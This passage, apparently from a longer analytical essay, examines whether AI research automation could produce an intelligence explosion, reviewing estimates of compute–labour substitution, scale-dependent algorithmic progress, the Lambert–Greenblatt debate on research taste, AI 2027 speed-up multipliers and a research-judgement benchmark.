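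Davidson accepted the historical argument against the simple version of the formula, and it made him more confident that ρ is above −0.2. He thought the argument was much weaker if the second input is near-frontier experiments, because their number hasn't grown by many orders of magnitude.

Parker Whitfill objected to the historical argument. Compute had become vastly cheaper relative to wages, so companies would use more of it per researcher unless the two were perfect complements. Measuring how well compute and researchers substitute for each other requires comparing the change in the ratio of compute to researchers with the change in their relative prices.

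### Whitfill and Wu's estimates

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) make that comparison for four AI companies. They first show what depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma).

If σ is below 1, research effort has a ceiling however many AI researchers there are. Once effort is close to that ceiling, the growth rate of software is roughly a constant divided by A^β, so it falls with every improvement if β is positive. It could keep rising only if β were negative, meaning that ideas got easier to find as they accumulated. But then a fixed team of humans could set off an explosion without any AI researchers. Whitfill and Wu call this "fairly implausible", and it conflicts with the usual finding that steady progress needs ever more research. An elasticity below 1 therefore rules out lasting acceleration unless experiments come to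 need less compute. It still allows a burst of acceleration before effort nears the ceiling.

If σ is above 1, r only has to exceed the ordinary threshold of 1. If σ is exactly 1, r has to be high enough to make up for the weight of compute.

To estimate σ, Whitfill and Wu assume that companies buy whatever mix of staff and compute does a given amount of research most cheaply. The mix then follows this equation:

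ln(compute per employee) = σ · ln(wage / price of compute) + constant

σ measures how strongly companies react to changes in wages relative to the price of compute. If wages double relative to the price of compute and companies respond by doubling compute per employee, σ is 1 and the split of the budget between wages and compute doesn't change. If they more than double it, σ is above 1.

The data consist of 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, with only two or three for each of the last two companies. Headcounts come from PitchBook, a business database, and include staff who do no research. Wages come from financial statements where these exist and otherwise from job advertisements, salary websites and news reports. For compute prices, Whitfill and Wu used rental rates for the chips each company was probably using, adjusted for the chips'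 speed.

Research compute was the hardest to measure. Whitfill and Wu added up Epoch AI's estimates of the training compute of each company's models and assumed that research compute was always one third of the total. The ratio comes from a press report about OpenAI's spending in 2024.

Whitfill and Wu ran two versions of the analysis. The baseline uses research compute as the input. The frontier version replaces it with the number of near-frontier experiments, which is research compute divided by training compute and multiplied by a constant for how far researchers can extrapolate from smaller runs. In practice, the frontier version adds training compute to the equation as a control. The table gives the estimates of σ, with standard errors in brackets.

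| Data used | Baseline | Frontier version |
|---|---|---|
| All observations | 2.58 (0.34) | −0.10 (0.18) |
| 2020 onwards | 1.49 (0.67) | −0.77 (0.46) |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 (0.45) | −0.13 (0.13) |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 (0.56) | −0.01 (0.28) |
| Adjusted compute prices | 0.89 (0.10) | −0.13 (0.12) |

Labour easily replaces compute in the baseline version but can't replace experiments at all in the frontier version. The model doesn't allow a negative elasticity, but the frontier estimate of −0.10 is statistically indistinguishable from zero, the value for perfect complements. When Whitfill and Wu also allow for errors in the underlying data, the standard errors on the main estimates rise to 0.66 and 0.42.

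The estimate of σ reverses because computing power became much cheaper relative to wages, while near-frontier experiments became more expensive. Companies devoted a growing share of their spending to computing power as its relative price fell, which implies that they were using it in place of labor, so σ comes out above 1. But the largest training runs grew faster than computing got cheaper, so the price of one near-frontier experiment rose faster than wages. Companies still shifted their spending towards experiments, which implies that experiments were hard to replace with labor, so σ comes out below 1.

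Both results are fragile. Whitfill and Wu describe the results of their checks as qualitatively similar, but adjusting compute prices lowers the baseline estimate of σ to 0.89, below the threshold of 1. With data from 2020 onwards, the error is large enough that σ could also be below 1.

The frontier version has a deeper problem because it assumes that research compute is always a third of training compute. This makes the number of near-frontier experiments constant, and Whitfill and Wu warn that the estimate "could be badly wrong" if the ratio changed. It also means that once the equation controls for training compute, research compute has no variation of its own left, and only headcount can still respond to prices. An estimate near zero then means that headcount didn't react to relative prices for a given amount of training compute, which is weak evidence about whether researchers can do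 without experiments.

Whitfill and Wu note that if the baseline were correct, adding training compute shouldn't have changed the estimate. But the change is weak evidence about which version is right, because training compute is on both sides of the equation. Otherwise, it would be a good reason to prefer the frontier version.

Later work hasn't settled the question. Cunningham and colleagues list a shortage of experiment compute only as a possibility. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, models only the compute that runs AI researchers and deliberately leaves out the compute for their experiments. Tadepalli's finding that an explosion occurs in 49 percent of simulations therefore doesn't account for a shortage of compute for experiments.

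### How companies divide their compute

Better spending data from the companies would remove the need for the fixed one-third ratio, and some figures now exist. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024, only about a tenth of it on the final training runs of models it released. The estimate relies on press reports of documents that OpenAI showed investors in September 2024, so the figures for the last quarter were projections. The reports listed training and research separately, but Epoch combined them because it didn't know how OpenAI distinguished them.

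Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, added two Chinese companies that had disclosed their spending before going public. Final training runs took 9.6 percent of R&D compute spending at OpenAI, 12.3 percent at Z.ai and 22.6 percent at MiniMax. The rest went to experiments at various scales, synthetic training data and unreleased models.

These are shares of spending. Experiments probably account for a smaller share of the actual computing, because they leave chips idle more often than final runs do. Even so, OpenAI spent about nine times as much on other research as on final runs, which is far from Whitfill and Wu's ratio of one to three. A wrong ratio doesn't distort their estimates if it was wrong by the same factor every year, but nobody has published figures that would show whether it was.

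The division also limits how much compute a company could move to experiments if its stock of chips stopped growing. Giving up final training runs would give OpenAI only about a tenth more compute for experiments. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) puts OpenAI's compute in 2025 at roughly half for research and development and half for serving users, so moving the users' half to research would about double the research supply. A doubling is small compared with a thousandfold increase in labour, and the AI researchers would need some of those chips to run on. It is also smaller than OpenAI's recent growth, since its computing power roughly quadrupled in 2024 and again in 2025.

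### Correcting r for compute

Ho and Whitfill apply the objection to the estimates of r. They use the borderline case, where ρ equals 0, so their correction doesn't depend on a hard ceiling. Based on OpenAI's spending, they give compute about two thirds of the weight and labour one third. When software doubles on a fixed stock of chips, labour doubles, but research effort rises only by a factor of 2^(1/3), or 1.26. The effective r is therefore one third of the original.

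This cuts their central estimates from 1.2–1.9 to 0.4–0.6, and the estimate based on OpenAI's staff and chips from 0.96 to 0.32. The uncorrected r must now be above 3 for progress to accelerate, and the top of their 90 percent interval for language models is only just above that, at 3.2. If ρ is below zero, the correction starts at the same size and gets larger as labour grows.

A proponent can dispute the weights given to labour and compute. Eth and Davidson halved their range for r to allow for fixed compute, which is equivalent to giving labour half the weight. Halving the range of 1.2 to 1.9 would give 0.6 to 0.95. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) gives labour a weight of 70 percent, because staff costs make up about that share of research spending in general. With that weight, the range would be 0.8 to 1.3.

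The general figure seems a poor guide to AI companies, which spend unusually heavily on equipment. In Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?*, a researcher on Google DeepMind's Gemini team guesses that the programme would be maybe five times faster with ten times the compute. This implies a weight of about 0.7 for compute, close to Ho and Whitfill's. Epoch's figures for 2024 might imply a higher weight. If everything except final training runs counts as research, OpenAI spent about $4.5 billion on research compute and $700 million on salaries, which would make compute 87 percent of the total. That is probably too high, since the salary figure leaves out equity pay. Spending shares can also understate labour's weight if a company can't hire as many good researchers as it would like.

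A proponent can also argue that the starting value of r is too low. Ho's best guess of tenfold software progress a year raises the OpenAI estimate to about 2.0, but Ho and Whitfill's weights reduce that by two-thirds, which leaves it below the threshold of 1. Passing the threshold with those weights would take something like Eth and Davidson's further corrections for post-training and gains in capability.

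Davidson's argument that experiments need less compute as software improves is a more complete answer. Suppose that each doubling of software efficiency also doubles the number of useful experiments the same chips can run. Research effort then doubles, whatever the weights on labour and experiments, and the full r of 1.2 to 1.9 applies. If the number of experiments grows by only half a doubling, effort grows by two thirds of a doubling and r is 0.8 to 1.3. The argument holds even when ρ is below zero, as long as experiments keep up with labour, because neither input becomes scarce relative to the other.

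The saving disappears if useful experiments must always be a fixed fraction of the size of the largest training run and the company puts every efficiency gain into making its largest model more capable. The company could instead hold its models' capability constant for a while, which would let it train each new version with less compute, run more experiments and build up a larger workforce of equally capable AI researchers. It would still have to use small models to find improvements that also work in the large ones it eventually wants to build.

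## Whether small experiments predict large models: Gundlach and co-authors on algorithmic progress

A company with a fixed stock of chips can test many ideas if experiments using a thousandth of the computing power of a full training run give results that also hold for the full-sized model. The objection about scarce compute would then be much weaker. If the results don't hold, researchers have to experiment at close to full size, as Whitfill and Wu assume in the version of their analysis where the loop stalls.

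In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues rebuilt older language models and compared them with newer ones. They started from Ho's 2024 estimate that software had made language models about 22,000 times more efficient to train between 2012 and 2023. They wanted to know which inventions had produced that gain, and whether those inventions helped small models as much as large ones.

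### Removing improvements one at a time

Gundlach and co-authors first experimented on a Transformer with 3.6 million parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a network. They put back one older component at a time and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same prediction error on new text. Moving the step that keeps the network's internal numbers in a stable range gave the largest improvement, reducing the compute needed by a factor of 1.87. A better optimiser, the procedure that adjusts the parameters during training, reduced it by a factor of 1.67. A newer way of marking word positions reduced it by a factor of 1.44, and a newer activation function (the formula each artificial neuron applies to its input) by a factor of 1.17.

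Multiplying the savings from separate tests suggests that four of the changes together should have made the model 3.55 times as efficient, but the measured gain was only 1.33 times. (Comparing individual training runs instead of fitted curves gives 2.7.) Researchers who tested ideas one at a time in small models would therefore overestimate the combined gain, even before scaling up.

Before the Transformer, the usual language model was the LSTM, which reads text one word at a time. At this small scale, the modern Transformer was 7.9 times as efficient as the LSTM. Gundlach and colleagues took rough figures from other studies for three changes they couldn't easily test: better data, better ways of splitting text into tokens, and "mixture-of-experts" models, which use only part of the network for each token. These bring the total efficiency gain to about 76-fold, still nearly 300 times too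 small to explain Ho's estimate.

### Gains that grow with the training run

Gundlach and colleagues then trained both designs at a range of sizes, up to 20.5 million parameters for the LSTM and 29 million for the Transformer. They fitted each set of results with a scaling law, a formula that relates prediction error L to training compute T:

L = 1.9 + a · T^(−b)

The 1.9 is the error that would remain with unlimited compute. The exponent b, which measures how quickly the rest of the error falls, was 0.093 for the Transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM. The Transformer is therefore a scale-dependent improvement, meaning its benefit grows with the size of the training run. With these exponents, each tenfold increase in the Transformer's compute multiplies its advantage over the LSTM by about 2.4.

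A Transformer with four of its newer components removed had an exponent of 0.089, close to that of the modern Transformer. Those components help by about the same factor at every size tested.

The other scale-dependent change was a better rule for dividing compute between a larger model and more training text. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and his co-authors concluded from fairly small runs that most extra compute should go into the model. Under their rule, a developer with ten times the compute would train a model 5.4 times as large on 1.9 times as much text. Jordan Hoffmann and others found in 2022 that model size and the amount of text should grow about equally, a rule known as Chinchilla scaling. By Gundlach and colleagues' formula, following Kaplan's rule uses about 1.2 times as much compute as necessary at 10^20 arithmetic operations and about 18 times as much at 10^24.

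The next table extrapolates all these gains to the scale of a typical notable model in 2023, about 1.3 × 10^22 operations.

| Change | Efficiency gain at the scale of 2023 | Number of doublings |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to Transformer, using Kaplan's rule | 352 times | 8.5 |
| Kaplan's rule to Chinchilla scaling | 3.7 times | 1.9 |
| Everything else they included | 2.6 times | 1.4 |
| Total | about 3,360 times | 11.7 |

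The Transformer and Chinchilla scaling account for 88 percent of the doublings. The total is 6.5 times smaller than Ho's. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that better data, better tokens, many small innovations or errors in their own exponents could explain the difference.

The exponents fit the small runs closely, but the extrapolation to 2023 is much less certain. The total would fall from 3,360 to 485 if the gap between the two exponents were 25 percent smaller, and rise to about 35,900 if it were 25 percent larger. In either case, the two scale-dependent changes would still account for most of the total. The LSTM results are a particular weakness because researchers spent years learning how to scale Transformers, whereas Gundlach and colleagues found very little work on scaling LSTMs. Better tuning might have given the LSTM a steeper curve and reduced the Transformer's advantage.

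The estimates have already changed once. *On the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, MIT FutureTech's summary of the original version of its research, attributes 91 percent of the gain to the two changes. That version estimated a total gain of more than 20,000-fold. The revised total is lower partly because it stops at the scale of 2023 training runs, while the original included runs about 15 times as large.

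### How much progress depended on growing compute

According to these estimates, the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew from about 77-fold at the scale of 2017 to 352-fold at the scale of 2023. Researchers usually measure software progress as the gain in capability that extra compute doesn't explain. That method would count the growing advantage as new software, even though it came from using an old invention in larger training runs.

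The measured pace of progress also depends on the model used for comparison. As training runs grow, mixture-of-experts models appear to become 63 percent more efficient each year relative to LSTMs, but they stay about twice as efficient as ordinary Transformers.

Cunningham and colleagues summarise the study's yearly rates as about 1.5 times at small scale and 2.5 times at the frontier (2.1 in the revised version). If I use the 1.5 and 2.5 rates in Ho and Whitfill's calculation for OpenAI's staff and chips, r is about 0.35 and 0.8 respectively, both below the threshold of 1. The comparison is rough because the rates cover only the main training stage and mostly earlier years.

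The small-scale rate isn't necessarily the right one for a software-only explosion, because a company that stopped buying chips would still have a very large stock of them. If its AI researchers invented something as good as the Transformer, it would get the full benefit at frontier scale almost at once. It would miss only the further gains from using the invention in ever larger training runs.

Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, published in August 2026, argues that scale dependence could make an explosion less or more likely. Past progress at fixed compute was slower than it seemed, which is a reason to expect slower progress in the future. But larger training runs may also make new kinds of improvement possible, and past progress would then be a poor guide. If an explosion began with training runs of 10^32 operations, many improvements might be available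 that nobody could have used at 10^27. This possibility is a reason to be less confident in any forecast, but it isn't evidence that those improvements exist.

### Ideas that small tests misjudge

If an improvement helps only in large training runs, researchers who test it in a small one may reject it. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that some ideas might even make small models worse while making large ones better.

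Gundlach and co-authors' main example doesn't show that small experiments can miss a better design, because the Transformer already beat the LSTM by a factor of 7.9 in very small runs. A small test would have picked the Transformer but greatly underestimated its value. Chinchilla scaling is a better example, because at 10^20 operations it was barely distinguishable from Kaplan's rule.

The reinforcement learning used for reasoning models may be another, because a model that almost never solves a problem has few successes to learn from. In his review for Epoch AI, Ho thinks this training would plausibly have been a waste of time with a model as small as GPT-2. Forethought also expects the benefits to depend on scale but calls the evidence inconclusive.

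Small tests can also be too favourable. Ho cites Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5, as saying that many innovations "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale". Forethought cites a study that found that filtering training data helps when compute is scarce but eventually does harm as compute grows. Because small tests can err in both directions, a company can't simply test many ideas at small scale and keep the ones that do best.

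### An extreme case with fixed training compute

Cunningham and colleagues use a deliberately extreme model to show how scale dependence could stop the feedback loop. The usual assumption is that capability C is the product of software quality A and training compute T, so that doubling either one doubles capability. They replace it with

C = min(A, T) × T

where min(A, T) means whichever of A and T is smaller. Better software helps only until A reaches T. After that, the training run is too small to make use of further improvements. The table starts with A at 10 and T at 100, in arbitrary units.

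| What changes | A | T | Usual model: A × T | Extreme model: min(A, T) × T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Software improves tenfold | 100 | 100 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Software improves tenfold again | 1,000 | 100 | 100,000 | 10,000 |
| Software improves tenfold again | 10,000 | 100 | 1,000,000 | 10,000 |
| Training compute grows tenfold | 10,000 | 1,000 | 10,000,000 | 1,000,000 |

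With T fixed at 100, capability can't rise above T², or 10,000. AI researchers could keep finding better algorithms, but these would no longer produce better AI researchers, so this part of the loop would stop. Software that let finished systems run on less compute could still increase their number.

In the last row, compute grows tenfold and capability a hundredfold. An economist who used the usual model would attribute a factor of ten to compute and the other factor of ten to new software, although the software has not changed. If past progress followed this pattern, the estimates of r are too high, as Ho suspects.

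The ceiling depends on the size of the training run, which the company can increase for a while without buying chips. Given how OpenAI divided its compute in 2024, moving all research compute to one final run might raise T about tenfold and the ceiling a hundredfold. But this would leave no compute for experiments, and the company could do it only once.

Nobody claims the extreme model describes real AI systems. Gundlach and colleagues found an advantage that grows smoothly with compute, with no point at which better software suddenly stops helping. Cunningham and colleagues say the study shows "conclusively" that the usual model is wrong. That seems fair for the small runs, where the slopes clearly differ, but the size of the effect at the frontier is still an extrapolation.

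### Researchers may have looked for large-scale methods

Cunningham and colleagues also reply to the pessimistic reading. AI companies expected their compute to keep growing, so they had good reason to look for methods that work well in large training runs. They had little reason to look for methods that needed far more compute than they had, and couldn't have tested them. If compute stopped growing, human or AI researchers might turn to methods that get more out of a training run of fixed size. Economists use the term "directed technical change" for the way incentives influence which technologies people invent.

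This would answer one of Ho's doubts. He thinks large gains at fixed training compute are probably hard to find, because otherwise researchers would have found them already. But researchers may not have looked very hard.

Some evidence suggests that such gains are possible. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b does much better than GPT-3 on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, although the two used about the same training compute. Ho calculates that this implies software improved by a factor of 2 to 5 a year. He also notes that AI systems improved in the year before his review without much growth in training compute, probably because of better data. Some of these gains may still depend on large training runs elsewhere, because a small model can learn from text written by a larger one. The usual count of the small model's training compute leaves out the compute used to train the larger one.

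Academic research provides a partial test, since many academics have long been limited to small training runs. At 10^16 operations, Gundlach and colleagues estimate a total software gain of only about 20-fold, less than the 32-fold gain they attribute to better hardware over ten years. One might expect a larger software gain if small-scale improvements were easy to find. But Gundlach and colleagues looked mainly at inventions that became standard in modern language models, so they would probably have left out any method that helped small models and failed in large ones. The low figure is therefore weak evidence against the reply, which Cunningham and colleagues don't test themselves.

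### Extrapolating from several small runs

Chan and colleagues give a different reason for optimism. Researchers already use scaling laws to predict the results of large training runs from very small ones, and these predictions might improve with more work. A researcher who tests an idea at several sizes, instead of just one, can see whether its benefit grows with size and extend the curve to larger runs.

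Gundlach and colleagues' experiments support this reply. They found the Transformer's steeper curve in runs more than ten thousand times smaller than those of 2023, and a full set of runs took about 12 hours on eight chips. Their conclusion about large models is extrapolated from these small runs, so anyone who accepts it is relying on small experiments to predict how large models behave.

Gundlach and colleagues knew in advance that the Transformer would succeed, whereas a company has to choose among many untested ideas. Each idea also needs its own tuning, because a good idea tested with poor settings can easily look bad. For every design, Gundlach and colleagues tried eight learning rates (the size of each adjustment during training) at each of 11 sizes. Their LSTM did better when they switched off one of the settings recommended in earlier research.

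Kaplan's rule shows how such an extrapolation can fail. Later researchers traced the error to the small size of the runs, the way his team counted parameters, and a warm-up period that didn't change with the length of training. Better methods could have avoided some of the error, as Chan and colleagues hope. But the mistake mattered little at the sizes where it was easy to test, and much more at the sizes companies wanted to reach.

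Prediction error on text is also much easier to forecast from small experiments than the abilities that matter for AI research. Cunningham and colleagues report that scaling laws for reinforcement learning remain largely unpublished, and Gundlach and colleagues left reinforcement learning out of their experiments. The AI companies may know more, since they can compare their predictions from small runs with the results of large ones.

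## Whether AI can choose the right research: the exchange between Lambert and Greenblatt

Because small experiments can mislead in both directions, progress depends heavily on judging which ideas to test, at what size, and how to interpret the results. AI researchers call this skill research taste. AI systems with excellent taste would weaken the objection about scarce compute. But if AI could write any program and still chose experiments badly, research would move only as fast as human scientists could direct it.

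In 2025, after the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, Nathan Lambert and Ryan Greenblatt argued about whether AI can choose the right research. Lambert explained his doubts in *State of play of AI progress*, on Interconnects, and Greenblatt answered in the comments.

### Lambert's reasons for expecting brakes

Lambert agrees that AI can speed up some research by making code more efficient and carrying out experiments that someone else has designed. But he argues that for progress to accelerate as much as *AI 2027* predicts, these two tasks would have to be the only things holding research back. He says researchers spend much of their time exploring data and building intuitions, and sometimes start a large training run on little more than a hunch.

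Lambert's example comes from Tülu 3, a family of language models he helped to train. His team added a small set of artificial examples of following instructions, and the models also got better at mathematics and reasoning. He calls this a "lucky find" because nobody could have reached it by raising a score step by step. The example also partly supports the other side, because whoever runs the most experiments will have the most lucky finds, and AI researchers could run a great many experiments if they had the chips.

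He also doubts that current training methods produce good taste, because they reward models for narrow, measurable results. He expects AI researchers to use rapid trial and error to improve the same kinds of scores. That would make the next model a bit better, but he doesn't think it would give anyone the idea of training GPT-3, or of scaling up reinforcement learning to build the first reasoning models. More practice at coding might even narrow what the models can do.

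Fast-rising benchmark scores don't convince him that models are getting better at choosing research, because companies treat popular benchmarks as training goals and pay for new data that looks almost identical to the test questions. A model may improve quickly at everything a company trains it to do without improving at choosing research.

In the discussion under the essay, one reply to a reader was that AI models can probably produce better ideas than people if they produce enough of them, but that this is useless if they can't pick those ideas out. Suppose one idea in a hundred is good and a company can run only ten tests. If it chooses ideas at random, it has about a one in ten chance of finding a good one, whether the AI has produced a thousand ideas or a million. If its choices were ten times as likely to be good, it would find one good idea on average.

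### Greenblatt's answer, step by step

Greenblatt calls *AI 2027* "quite aggressive, but plausible". He summarises its argument roughly as follows:

1. AI could fully automate research engineering within a few years, or at least has more than a 20 percent chance of doing so.
2. Fast, cheap engineering would make AI research about five times as fast.
3. Starting from such a system, unaided humans would need about five years to build one that can do all of AI research. With AI help, they would need much less.
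4. The new system would beat humans at every part of the job, including the choice of experiments, and research would be about 25 times as fast.
5. Improvement would continue well past the best humans, and the speed-up would keep growing.

Greenblatt points out that the scenario already accepts much of Lambert's criticism. Automated coding gives only a fivefold speed-up, and the forecast allows for years of human work between an AI that is an excellent coder and one that is an excellent researcher. Greenblatt himself expects automated coding to give a speed-up of about three. He therefore concludes that he and Lambert must disagree about how much automated coding would help and how long the step from coder to researcher would take.

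Greenblatt thinks unaided humans with a fixed stock of chips would need 3 to 10 years for that next step, rather than 30. Machine learning went from AlexNet to GPT-4 in about a decade, and he feels that was a much bigger advance than going from coder to researcher. He acknowledges that growing compute drove a substantial part of that decade's progress, so the comparison is a weak guide to what researchers could do with fixed chips.

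Greenblatt's other reason is that a company could train taste directly. It can reward an AI system when its idea improves a model, at least in small experiments. It can also train a system to forecast the results of training runs. These proposals answer Lambert's complaint that research has no clear score, but they depend on small experiments, and a system might learn to choose ideas that work only in small models. Greenblatt says only that the skill "might transfer". He also hopes that AI will generalise from tasks that are easy to check to tasks that aren't, as it often has before.

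Lambert replied that he and Greenblatt differed on "very low level assumptions". He doubted the fivefold speed-up from coding, and he thought the five-year estimate wasn't well grounded. Greenblatt agreed about the estimate but said any forecast requires some guess.

Lambert and Greenblatt disagree about two things. Lambert doesn't think progress in the areas where AI is improving will necessarily bring scientific reasoning and intuition, so he expects AI to develop good research taste late. He also says that large gains in research speed come from compute rather than ability, which would make good taste less valuable even once AI had it. Greenblatt thought the first point might be a big crux. He wasn't sure he understood the second, and asked whether it meant that even arbitrarily good researchers running 100 times faster would make little difference.

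Lambert also doubts that companies will give AI systems billions of dollars' worth of chips for research, and he suggests watching whether research gets a shrinking share of compute. Greenblatt answers that if the AI systems made fast progress, the savings would easily pay for their chips, because the cost of a given level of AI performance was already falling 9- to 40-fold a year. But that only follows if the AI systems are good at research, which is what he and Lambert disagree about.

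### How *AI 2027* puts a number on taste

The multipliers of 5 and 25 come from *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025), one of the research papers behind the scenario. Kokotajlo and Lifland divide research into selecting experiments and carrying them out, and count interpreting the results as part of selection. They assume that a "superhuman coder" makes coding about 100 times faster, but the overall speed-up is much smaller because researchers still have to wait for experiments and decide what to do next.

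They estimate it by multiplying several guesses. Fast coding would let a company concentrate its chips on the most urgent project (1.5 to 3 times faster), run smaller experiments where possible (1.2 to 2 times) and waste less compute on bugs and failed runs (1.2 to 2 times). With two smaller adjustments, the product is 5.8, and they settle on 5. The same method gives 417 for a superhuman AI researcher, which they reject as too high. They acknowledge that this is a reason to lower the coding estimate too, and it makes Greenblatt's figure of 3 look reasonable.

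For the superhuman researcher they prefer another calculation:

| Change | Effect on the pace of research |
|---|---|
| Every researcher works 30 times faster | 7 times |
| There are 30 times as many researchers | 3 times |
| All of them are as good as the company's best | 2.5 times |
| They are near-copies and share blind spots | roughly halves it |
| Total | about 26 times |

The first factor is 7 rather than 30 because a researcher who thinks 30 times faster has a thirtieth of the compute for each hour of thought. Kokotajlo and Lifland estimated the effect of that shortage by starting from a poll of six AI safety researchers and adjusting the result for companies that rely more on compute.

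The third factor comes from a survey of eight researchers, apparently the same one Davidson used to argue against a strict compute bottleneck. The eight were friends of Kokotajlo and Lifland who worked or had worked at OpenAI or Google DeepMind. They compared a company staffed entirely by people as good as its best researcher with one staffed entirely by people of median ability, and their median answer was 6.25. When the question covered only research taste, the answer was 3.25.

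No real company is staffed entirely by median researchers. Kokotajlo and Lifland assume that replacing today's mixed staff with only the best researchers would give half the gain in multiplicative terms, a factor of 2.5 (2.5 × 2.5 = 6.25). That is well below the 5.7-fold ceiling implied by the manufacturing figure, so the survey is much weaker evidence against that figure than it first seemed.

Above human level, almost all of the forecast speed-up comes from better taste. Kokotajlo and Lifland define a "superintelligent AI researcher" as one whose lead over the best human is twice the best human's lead over the median, on a logarithmic scale. They therefore apply the survey's factor of 3.25 twice, which gives about 10 and raises the speed-up from 25 to 250. They think taste could eventually improve by a factor of 1,000 or more over the best humans, since the differences between people show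 no sign of flattening out near the top. This reasoning extrapolates from eight people's opinions of their colleagues to minds that nobody has observed, and Kokotajlo and Lifland call it "highly speculative".

### From multipliers to months

Each multiplier shortens the human work still to be done. If the speed-up rises steadily from m₁ to m₂ on a logarithmic scale during work that would take unaided humans H years, the calendar time is

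H × (1/m₁ − 1/m₂) / ln(m₂/m₁)

The next table applies this formula to the step from superhuman coder to superhuman researcher. The first row uses the forecast's medians, and the second uses Greenblatt's lower figure for coding. Lambert gave no numbers, so the last two rows only illustrate his position.

| Case | Work for unaided humans | Speed-up, start to end | Calendar time |
|---|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027* forecast | 4 years | 5 to 25 | 5 months |
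| Coding helps less | 4 years | 3 to 25 | 7 months |
| AI acquires taste slowly | 30 years | 2 to 25 | 5.5 years |
| It acquires taste slowly, and taste adds little | 30 years | 2 to 5 | 10 years |

Greenblatt's doubt about coding adds only about two months. The time AI needs to acquire taste matters far more, and that estimate has the least evidence behind it. Kokotajlo and Lifland give a 15 percent chance that the first superhuman coder will already be a superhuman researcher or nearly one. They give a 55 percent chance that it will need only better training exercises, such as predicting an experiment's result before it runs, though they concede that the right answers for such exercises may be hard to obtain. They give the remaining 30 percent to a gap that requires new science to close, perhaps because research calls for learning from very little data.

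### Taste as a multiplier on experiments

In December 2025 the group replaced its forecast with AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), which tracks taste separately from coding. The model first combines coding labour and experiment compute into X, the rate at which a company gets through experiments. It then multiplies X by taste, T, which measures how much the company gains from each one. In the notation of the growth law, software quality A improves at the speed

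dA/dt = A^(1−β) · T · X

With a fixed stock of chips, X levels off no matter how much coding labour the company has, but T has no such limit until it nears the most that any intelligence could achieve. Researchers who choose twice as well therefore make progress twice as fast with the same experiments.

Whether progress accelerates then depends on how quickly taste improves. If taste doubles m times whenever software quality doubles, the growth rate is proportional to A^(m−β). If β is 0.5, the growth rate falls by 7 percent with each doubling of software quality when that doubling improves taste by 32 percent (m = 0.4), and rises by 7 percent when it improves taste by 52 percent (m = 0.6). The group calls acceleration from taste alone a "taste-only singularity".

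With Lifland's median settings, improvements in taste alone don't produce an intelligence explosion. If only taste improved, each doubling of the speed-up that AI gives to research would take 20 percent longer than the one before. In the *AI 2027* forecast, each doubling took only about 0.7 times as long as the one before. By the growth law, the ratio m/β, which corresponds to r here, has fallen from about 2 to about 0.8. The uncertainty is large, since doublings get faster in 38 percent of the simulations, and 17 percent are at least as explosive as the old median.

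AI Futures Project attributes most of this change to a slower estimate of how fast AI improves at taste. It previously inferred the rate from the guess about human working years. It now uses historical data on how quickly AI has moved through the range of human performance on various measures. These data are a better basis for the estimate, but they cover other skills, and Lambert objects that taste may not improve the way those skills do.

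Research taste may also depend on the scarce chips. If researchers learn it mainly by running experiments, AI systems can't improve it much faster than their experiments finish. But one AI system could learn from every experiment in the company, whereas a human researcher sees only a few.

In the model, the top human researchers, who are about three standard deviations above the median, are 3.7 times as good as the median at getting value from experiments. By the same rule, a system nine standard deviations above the median would be about 45 times as good. Researchers can roughly check the rule within the human range by asking how much better some colleagues are than others, but they can't check it at nine standard deviations.

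With Lifland's settings, the model gives a 26 percent chance that AI goes from fully automated coding to superintelligence in under a year, and a 43 percent chance in under three years. He raises these to 30 and 60 percent, mainly because the model leaves out the automation of chip production and the wider economy, and because companies might turn to research that needs less compute. These forecasts include growth in the stock of chips, so they overstate the chance of reaching superintelligence that quickly through software alone.

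### A test of research judgement

A direct test of taste is to show AI systems several proposals and see whether they choose the best. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tried this in *TASTE* with proposals for AI safety research. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals, and experienced safety researchers scored them from 1 to 5. Four researchers independently scored each group of proposals, discussed their disagreements in pairs and then revised their scores.

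The final benchmark has 92 pairs of proposals. In each pair, researchers who said they were strongly confident gave the proposals scores that differ by at least two points. Other researchers agree with the preferred choice an estimated 77 percent of the time. The best AI model, Anthropic's Fable 5, agreed 60 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. With so few pairs, each model's score is uncertain by about 10 percentage points, and almost all the models were within the range that guessing could produce. Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both were among the best models on general tests of working independently.

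A gap of this size would matter more when there are many ideas to choose from. Suppose a company compares eight proposals in a knockout tournament, and the judge has the same accuracy in every round. A judge who guesses would pick the best proposal 13 percent of the time. The AI, with 60 percent accuracy, would pick it 22 percent of the time, and the human, with 77 percent accuracy, would pick it 46 percent of the time, about twice as often as the AI.

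The result supports Lambert's claim that skill at coding and similar work doesn't automatically bring good judgement. It is also consistent with Greenblatt's expectation of years of human work between automated coding and automated research. The scores are too uncertain to show how fast judgement is improving. Baig and colleagues think future models could close the gap. Fable 5 reached 69 percent on 74 pairs that compared proposals written for different research questions.

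The benchmark also scores models on their agreement with researchers, and nobody ran the proposed projects to see which would have succeeded. A model with better taste than the researchers would lose points wherever it disagreed with them. The researchers often disagreed among themselves too, with an estimated agreement of only 53 percent before the discussions. The proposals may have been too similar to tell apart, or experts' taste may be less reliable than assumed in the survey behind *AI 2027*. A better test would compare how well AI and humans predict the results of experiments, preferably large ones, before they are run.

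### What happens if some tasks still need humans

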